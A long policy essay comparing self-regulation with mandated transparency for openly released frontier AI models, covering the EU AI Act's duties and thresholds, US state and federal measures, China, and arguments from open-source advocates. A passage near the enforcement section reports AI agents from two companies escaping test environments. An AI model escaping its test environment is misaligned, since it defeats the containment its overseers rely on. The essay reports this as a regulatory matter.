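# Self-regulation or mandated transparency for openly released frontier AI models

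## Open release, transparency and the kinds of rule

Once trained, a large AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, or train it further to change how it behaves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models to themselves and sell access, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Other companies, most of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download online. The best of these now trail the frontier (the highest capability at the time) by months.

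A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over what others do with the model. People outside the company therefore have good reason to ask what the model can do, what went into it and how the company tested it. They disagree about how to get answers. Supporters of self-regulation would rely on rules that developers and their communities set and enforce themselves, while supporters of mandated transparency want a law with penalties. Both camps use words like "open" and "transparent" rather loosely, and much of the disagreement is about what a developer publishes and exactly what a rule would require it to do.

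### What a release contains

Besides a model's weights, a developer can publish the training code and the training data. A developer that keeps the data private can still describe where it came from, how much there was and what was filtered out. A model card, the document that usually accompanies a model, describes its uses, tests, limits and risks, and a separate technical report may give fuller test results. The licence often includes an acceptable use policy, which lists things users must not do with the model.

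A fully open model comes with its weights, code and data, or with enough information about the data for someone else to rebuild the model. Full openness is rare among the most capable models. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the data recipe it requires. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together, so full openness is possible. But the consortium trained its model on public supercomputers, while commercial developers have to consider their competitors.

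Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released as downloadable weights on 4 November 2026, illustrates what a large release involves. *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese business site CafeF, puts the file at about 1.56 terabytes and says that running it takes a server with about eight specialised Nvidia processors. Anyone can download the model, but most people lack the hardware to run it at home. Ordinary users may use it freely, while very large operators need a separate agreement with Moonshot. According to CafeF, companies that open their weights usually withhold the data and the training method.

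Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, divide AI systems more finely, into eight components. These include computing power, system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model in use), operating records and the people who do the work. They argue that each component can be more or less open independently of the rest, but that governments mostly ask only whether the weights are public. They think this is harmful because treating openness as a yes-or-no question makes a ban look like one of the two natural answers.

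### Openness and transparency

Published weights reveal little about how a model was trained or tested. Training adjusts billions of numbers a tiny amount at a time, over an enormous body of text, and nobody can tell from the resulting numbers which books or websites were included. An outsider can sometimes get a model to repeat a passage it memorised, which shows that the passage was in the training data, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the passage was absent. The weights also don't record which safety tests the company ran, what it found, or why it decided to release the model.

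The clearest terms for this come from Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four of the researchers who score AI companies on disclosure each year. There, a model is open if its weights are public, and a company is transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Either can exist without the other. Open developers do disclose more on average, but the article names DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential, as quite opaque. (Nobel and colleagues define openness so that it includes transparency, which makes it harder to ask whether the one brings the other.)

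Open weights do, though, let outsiders check a developer's claims about what a model can do, which they can't do from documents such as model cards. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented processors instead of relying on DeepSeek's own service. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as American models two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which was fixed in advance and included unpublished tests, CAISI (2026) found it closer to a model eight months old. CAISI could not have learned from testing, however, what data DeepSeek had trained the model on.

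### Duties to disclose and duties to make safe

A transparency duty requires a developer to disclose facts about itself or its model, while a safety duty requires it to assess or reduce the model's risks. A company that must publish the results of whatever tests it ran is under a transparency duty, but a requirement to run a particular test, or to withhold a model that fails, is a safety duty. A law can combine the two, for example by requiring a company to publish a safety plan and then to follow it.

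The difference matters most for open-weight developers. They can meet most transparency duties on the day of release by publishing documents alongside the weights, but many safety duties depend on the developer still controlling the model afterwards. Nobel and colleagues give the example of California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have imposed obligations after release that open-weight developers could not meet, since they cannot patch or recall copies on other people's machines.

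### From norms to fines

Rules for developers range from voluntary to legally binding, and can be compared by who sets them, who checks compliance, and what happens to developers who ignore them.

| Kind of rule | Who sets it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal norms | Communities of developers and users | Anyone who cares to look | Criticism, loss of standing |
| Platform rules | The site that hosts the model | The site's staff | Removal of the page or the account |
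| Company commitments | The developer | The developer; journalists and legislators from outside | Embarrassment |
| Codes with legal backing | Drafters working under a statute | A regulator | Loss of an easy way to prove compliance; the statute still applies |
| Statutes with fines | A legislature | A regulator and the courts | Fines and orders |

Informal norms, platform rules and company commitments are all self-regulation. Publishing a model card with each model began as a norm. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face, where developers publish and download models, could make it a condition of listing, but it can enforce that condition only on its own site, and anyone with a copy of the weights can post them elsewhere.

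Even when a company's commitments are detailed, the company may still set the rules and judge its own compliance. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that when Meta released the open-weight model Muse Spark Open in October 2026, the company said the model had passed release criteria derived from its own safety framework. Meta wrote the framework, judged the model against it and announced the pass. Outsiders can complain when a company breaks a commitment, and sometimes they do. Google had publicly committed to release model cards and technical reports, but released those for its Gemini 2.5 model late. The consequence Stanford HAI records is scrutiny from British lawmakers, which is not a penalty.

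The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the main code with legal backing. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the EU AI Act. Meta refused to sign, according to TechCentral.ie, but the duties still apply to it, and breaches can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. California has also passed a law requiring frontier developers to disclose information about risks.

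Governments also have options outside this range. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe two from October 2026, neither of which requires public disclosure: a US Department of Homeland Security order that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian purchasing, and a proposal from China's Ministry of Commerce that companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology.

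### The European dispute of November 2023

The EU argued over this choice while finishing the AI Act. The European Commission's first draft regulated particular uses of AI. Models that could serve almost any use, which lawmakers then called foundation models, emerged later. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament both added obligations for the developers of these models.

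Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso tell the story from the side that wanted binding rules in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), published by the European think tank Open Future. Open Future had worried that the Parliament's version would overwhelm small open-source projects. In July 2023 it published a joint paper with Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and two open research groups, EleutherAI and LAION. They pointed out that well-run open projects already document their work, so basic documentation duties could apply to every foundation model, with heavier duties only for models that commercial operators deploy at scale. By mid-November Spain, which then chaired the Council, had put such a tiered scheme into a compromise text.

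France, Germany and Italy then said they would not support any binding regulation of foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

Keller and Warso called the phrase an oxymoron. That seems a little hasty, because a law can oblige companies to adopt a code and still leave them to write and police it. Such a scheme gives nobody outside the companies the power to check and punish them, and the two sides did disagree about that. Keller and Warso distrusted the scheme for two reasons. First, social media had grown up out of public view, and the EU had regulated it only afterwards. Second, a paper by a former OpenAI board member and others had classed investment in interpretable models and incentives for sharing information as costs. Keller and Warso concluded from this that even rich companies would avoid transparency unless the law required it. The analogy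 with social media is reasonable. The second reason is weak, because companies pay for many things, and the fact that transparency costs money doesn't show that they wouldn't pay for it. The only motive the article attributes to the three governments is the hope of an advantage in a global race, which is how their critics saw it.

The Parliament's negotiators responded with their own discussion paper. They rejected relying entirely on self-regulation and proposed basic technical transparency requirements for all general-purpose models, with further requirements on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for models that posed systemic risks.

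The final Act, on which negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, follows that outline. Every developer of a general-purpose model has transparency duties, and developers of systemic-risk models also have safety duties. According to TechCentral.ie, genuinely open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. In its paper, Open Future had drawn the line by how widely a model was used and how rich its operator was, whereas the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act also includes codes as a way to comply with binding duties, although the three governments had wanted codes in place of such duties.

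### How near the frontier open-weight models stand

These questions are urgent largely because open-weight models are not years behind closed ones. On a capability index compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap is 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 of April 2026 scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

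In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on a narrower measure, the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It tested them on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. The strongest open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older on the simulated networks. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI warns against applying the result to other capabilities, or taking it as a sign that open models will soon repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a later cyber estimate, from October, of 6 to 7 months.

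These estimates depend heavily on the tests used. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is double Epoch's average, and a LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, towards public tests. Four months is therefore probably optimistic for open models, and four to eight looks like a safer estimate.

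Developers of both closed and open models have also released new ones since. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new closed flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released within ten days of one another. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that France's Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that the Kimi model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. CafeF cautions that most scores for the newest Chinese models come from their makers.

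Chinese companies make most of the heavily used open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, eight of the ten most heavily used models in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Meta describes Muse Spark Open as the strongest American open-weight model, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Some releases have been promised but not yet made, including two that OhmyNews' Korean article *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* describes.

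| Maker | Model | Weights, as of November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Public since 4 November; 2.8 trillion parameters | CafeF |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | Public; top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash | Public | CafeF |
| Baidu (China) | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | Public since 5 November; no chat training yet | CafeF |
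| Tencent (China) | Hy4 | Preview public since August; final version promised | OhmyNews |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8-Max | Promised in August | OhmyNews |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open | Public since 15 October; 816 billion parameters | ETV Bharat |
| Mistral (France) | Large 4 | Public; about a trillion parameters | TechCentral.ie |

Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta announced two stronger models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and kept their weights private. According to TechCentral.ie, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. Alibaba did much the same when it launched the newer Qwen4-Max as a closed product three months after promising the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Some of the measured lag is therefore a business decision. If Wonder is as strong as Meta claims, Meta could shorten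 the lag within hours by releasing the model's weights.

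## What the law now requires of developers who publish weights

A company that puts a general-purpose AI model online for people in the EU to download has duties under the EU AI Act, even if the model is free and the company has no office in Europe. The Act calls the company the model's provider, a term that doesn't cover a hosting platform that only stores the file. These interpretations come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and has said it will follow them.

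### The four duties in Article 53

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every provider to produce technical documentation, information for downstream developers, a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

The technical documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists the model's architecture, its data, and the computing resources and energy used. The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life, but has to hand it over only when the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, asks for it.

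The provider must provide separate information, without waiting to be asked, to downstream developers who want to build the model into their own products. This information must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. It covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the formats it accepts, the infrastructure it needs, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider can withhold trade secrets.

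EU copyright law lets authors and publishers opt their works out of automated text and data mining. Providers need a copyright policy, mainly to detect and respect those opt-outs. One policy can cover all of a company's models.

Finally, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train each model, following a template from the AI Office. Of the four documents Article 53 requires, this is the only one the provider must publish. The law mostly requires disclosure to regulators and business partners, though people usually describe it as mandating transparency.

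### What the open-source exemption lifts

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream developers. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training data.

The European Commission takes its reasons for exempting open models from some duties from the AI Act's preamble. Open models help research and innovation, and the Act treats them as highly transparent if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. But a release may reveal little about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so the duties covering those two subjects still apply.

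The second half of this reasoning is sound, but the first half works better for downstream developers than for the regulator. Anyone who can download a model, read about its architecture and follow instructions for using it has most of what they need to build on it. But the technical documentation also covers the training process and test results, which nobody can learn from the weights. A small developer can therefore claim the exemption for its transparency without keeping any documentation of its safety tests for the AI Office to request.

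| Duty | Free licence, no systemic risk | Restrictive licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Information for downstream developers | Exempt | Required | Required |
| EU representative (non-EU developers) | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required | Required |
| Training-data summary | Required | Required | Required |
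| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No duty | No duty | Required |

### The conditions for claiming it

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The licence can require people to credit the original developer and to share modified versions on the same terms. The European Commission lists several terms that disqualify a licence: limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes, banning redistribution, requiring separate commercial licences for particular uses, and adding conditions once a product passes a certain number of users.

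On the Commission's reading, the separate agreement that Moonshot requires from very large operators of Kimi K3.1 Pro would alone cost it the exemption.

It is less clear whether a licence with an acceptable use policy counts as open source. The Commission first allows no restrictions on use beyond credit and sharing terms, but later accepts safety terms for areas where use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A ban on using the model to develop weapons would probably qualify, but a ban on using it to build a competing product probably wouldn't, since it protects only the developer.

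The developer also can't make money from access to the model. Charging for commercial use counts as monetisation even if academic use is free, and so does offering the model only on a website that charges visitors or shows them advertisements. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access counts too, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. Optional paid services are allowed, including premium versions with advanced features, so a company can apparently give away the weights and sell a hosted version.

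Lastly, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and what is needed to integrate it. A decent model card would cover most of this. The Act doesn't require the training code or the detailed description of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition does, so an open-weight model can qualify without being fully open.

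### Working out which rules apply

All of these duties apply only to general-purpose models, and the strictest apply only to those with systemic risk. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which is too vague for a developer to check, so the European Commission uses an indicative test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This test can wrongly include a model that only transcribes speech, which is not general-purpose however much computing its training took, and can wrongly exclude an unusually versatile model below the threshold.

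A developer can estimate the computing with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the fragments of text, often a few letters long, that the model reads in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

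Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens (an assumed figure). The formula gives 6 × 3 billion × 11 trillion, or about 2 × 10^23 operations. That is twice the Commission's indicative threshold, so even a model this small is probably a general-purpose model. The amount of training data matters as well as the model's size. Among the Commission's own examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22, while one with only 600 million parameters exceeds it because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

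Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, on any one token. The Commission's formula for training compute uses total parameters, but it applies only to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For other designs, the Commission tells developers to count the operations that training actually performs, which in effect means using the active parameters.

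A hypothetical model with 49 billion active parameters and a trillion in total would reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, after training on about 34 trillion tokens. Using the total parameter count in the formula by mistake would put that point at 1.7 trillion tokens. Because the calculation depends on active parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro's total of 2.8 trillion doesn't show whether it reaches the threshold.

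The formula covers only the main training run. For the 10^25 threshold, a developer must also count later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including samples it discarded. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and, if the model was distilled from a larger one (trained to imitate it), the training of that larger model. This last exclusion is generous, since a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability through distillation.

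Training the 49-billion-parameter model on an assumed 30 trillion tokens would have taken 8.8 × 10^24 operations. Another 1.2 × 10^24 in later training would take the model over the 10^25 threshold. The Commission also accepts estimates off by up to 30%, so the developer could report 8.8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was above 10^25.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Anyone can modify a model once its weights are published, but the Act doesn't specify when someone who does so takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission considers them a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

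For the 3-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is about 6.6 × 10^22 operations, or roughly 3.7 trillion tokens of further training. A hobbyist who fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens (an assumed but plausible amount) uses about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the original compute, and so has no obligations as a provider. A company that crossed the one-third threshold would have to document only its changes and the data it added.

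When a fine-tuner can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk one. A fine-tuner who exceeds that limit with a systemic-risk model also takes on all the safety duties and must notify the Commission.

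The Commission concedes that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute. The rule spares thousands of small developers paperwork, which seems right for most of them. But the amount of compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Someone could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute and, under the indicative test, have no duties as a provider. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, though its FAQ treats the one-third threshold as decisive.

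### What systemic risk adds

The open-source exemption never covers systemic-risk models, and the Commission's guidelines state that a free licence isn't sufficient for exemption. The exemption presumably rests on the idea that openness partly substitutes for documentation. But the Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities and by how widely the resulting harm could spread, and a licence that lets anyone copy and alter the model reduces neither.

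Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

An open-weight developer can do the evaluation and the first risk assessment before release, like any other developer. The other duties suit open release less well, because the developer may never learn of incidents on other people's computers, and protecting the weights from theft matters only until it publishes them. The Commission nevertheless expects providers to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life. It can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, though once the weights are published, the provider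 can do little more than take down the download page.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. It can argue that its model should be exempt from the systemic-risk classification, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards don't support that argument, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

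Some open-weight developers have a better argument. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that this level rises over time. Since even the best open-weight models trail the frontier, a developer could try to show that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission would look at benchmark scores and at how far the model exceeded the 10^25 threshold. It can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

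### The code of practice

The Act mostly sets goals, and the code of practice describes measures that would meet them. Independent experts delivered the code to the Commission in July 2025, and it covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and counts towards compliance with both Article 53 and Article 55. If a company signs, the Commission concentrates on checking whether it keeps to the code, and the company's commitments may also reduce a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of signing for that chapter.

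A company that doesn't sign the code, such as Meta, must show the AI Office by other adequate means that it complies. The Commission suggests that the company identify the gaps between its own measures and the code's, and warns that it may send non-signatories more requests for information and for access to their models.

Even signatories don't have to show the public everything they show the regulator. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, signatories send their safety frameworks and reports on individual models to the AI Office through a confidential platform. These submissions help the regulator but do little for a hospital or software company deciding whether to download a particular model.

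### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling therefore applies to every company with a turnover below €500 million, so the maximum fine is a far larger share of turnover for a start-up than for Meta.

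The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. It didn't postpone the model rules or the fines for breaking them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of turnover. The ban concerns systems that people sell or use, so it clearly covers a company that builds a "nudification" app on a downloaded model. It is less clear how far the ban applies to the model's developer, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 2027.

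The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then, but that the requests showed the regulator now expected companies to have their documents ready. Companies with systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55.

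In November the Commission followed up with specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Both companies had reported incidents, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the Commission always begins with requests for information and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She had earlier asked the largest companies how they monitor models after release, which she called an obligation under the Act. A company that publishes weights would find that question harder to answer than OpenAI and Anthropic, which can monitor activity on their own servers.

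In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil-society groups ask the Commission to press harder, using all its powers up to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing and test results. This reliance is a serious weakness for open-weight models in particular, because a developer under a free licence needs no technical documentation below 10^25 operations. Whether it must keep a record of its computing therefore depends on its own estimate of that computing.

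### California and New York

American states have set higher thresholds and require less of developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a model can easily fall under the EU's strictest duties but outside California's law. The model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold, nearly ten times the largest token count in the Commission's examples.

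Under SB 53, a developer that crosses the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments with each release. Each breach can cost them up to $1 million. The law thus combines transparency duties with a limited safety duty, because the state can penalise a company for not following its framework, but the company writes that framework itself.

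SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy, which fits a weight release. It requires security measures only for unreleased weights, whereas the EU's cybersecurity duty does not distinguish between released and unreleased weights.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

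### The US federal government

The federal government has no comparable law. The Trump administration set up a voluntary review of new frontier models before release, but it reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that in August the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. If the report is right, the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a review before release is the last chance to act on an open-weight model. The administration may have other reasons, such as not wanting to slow American companies that compete with Chinese open-weight developers. Its September 2026 accord with AI companies is also voluntary.

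Several of the many AI proposals in Congress would affect open weights without being about them. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, which is close to a pure transparency duty. A Senate draft reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) goes much further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, which could remove the statutes in California and New York. In September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems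 to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Law360).

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would probably change the most for open releases. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would require federal authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, with up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations. Publishing weights is a form of distribution, so a developer would need permission first. A new federal department could also order dangerous systems modified or made inoperative, which the developer of a widely downloaded model couldn't do. The bill was still in committee in early November.

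Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. They say it is unclear how Congress will respond, and think the states may move faster.

### China

China regulates AI mainly as a service to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to people in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators can also ask a company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data. The measures exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

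A company like Moonshot therefore has to comply when it runs a chatbot in China, but the measures don't specifically address publishing weights for people abroad. The approval scheme that the Ministry of Commerce proposed in October 2026 would directly cover transfers abroad. It would approve open-source technology automatically, so a Chinese developer could find it easier to publish a model worldwide than to share it privately with one foreign partner.

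## The case for relying on the norms of open communities

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes one of the fullest cases against regulating AI models themselves. Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, published it in July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. He was responding to a proposal for safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier developers. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. The only way to prevent misuse, he argued, is therefore to keep the model away from the public and offer a restricted service, such as a chatbot, instead. Full access would then belong to a few large companies and anyone who stole the weights. Howard thought this concentration of power could be more dangerous than the misuse.

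The argument returned in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had come close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral, signed an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). A later copy (Microsoft, 2026) listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined after first holding back, but Anthropic did not sign.

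The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that a broad community of researchers can find and fix weaknesses. But the letter is a case against bans and "premature restrictions", and it doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model card. Meta, which Stanford HAI had described as quite opaque, was among the first to sign. Many signatories also profit when other people run open models, most obviously Nvidia, which sells the processors. (Critics accused Anthropic of the opposite interest, protecting its closed models from competition.)

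Several defenders of open models accept some compulsory disclosure. Howard would let regulators require information about how developers built and trained a model, much as food companies must print nutrition labels. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) goes further by proposing that governments, if necessary, require a written justification for releasing a model and outside evaluations before release, which are already a safety duty. These writers oppose licensing, liability for what strangers do with a model, and limits on publishing weights. A case for self-regulation with no legal duties has to be assembled from their arguments about outside testing, flexible norms and rules on use, plus an older argument from economics about reputation.

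### Testing the model directly

The best argument for openness is that outsiders can test the model instead of trusting a document about it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, makes this argument in detail in comments to the US Commerce Department (CDT 2024). It distinguishes black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box audits, in which the auditor can also inspect the weights. A black-box auditor has to find problems by trial and error, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result. Publishing the weights allows outsiders to do both kinds of audit.

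Researchers studying whether language models judge people by their dialect found that GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence when a defendant's statement was in African American English. They couldn't run all their tests on GPT-4 because its weights were private. Other researchers used an open model to find attacks that they then tried on GPT-4, so openness can help people test closed models too.

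CDT also describes how a researcher found child sexual abuse material in LAION, a data set that developers of both open and closed models regularly used. He could find it because the data set was public. Someone with only the weights of a model trained on LAION would probably never have found the material. This is a strong example, but it supports publishing data, which few open-weight companies do.

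Supporters often compare open models with open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report faults. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, describe open source as a process for sharing, building and distributing technology publicly and transparently. But most open-weight companies develop their models in private and publish the result. As CDT concedes, people can't read weights the way they read code, and a malicious user has good reason to avoid a repaired version of a model.

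It is also uncertain whether wide access makes people safer overall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on the company's website. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He worried particularly about biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years at best. Amodei's company sells a closed model, but his point about timing is good, because outsiders who discover a dangerous ability after release may do so too late.

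### Flexible norms and rules about use

Norms can change faster than statutes. A group of mostly Google researchers proposed the model card in 2019, and developers adopted it without a law requiring it. Legislators had to add general-purpose models to the AI Act while negotiating it. Howard adds that bad rules can take decades to undo if someone profits from them, so governments should keep their options open.

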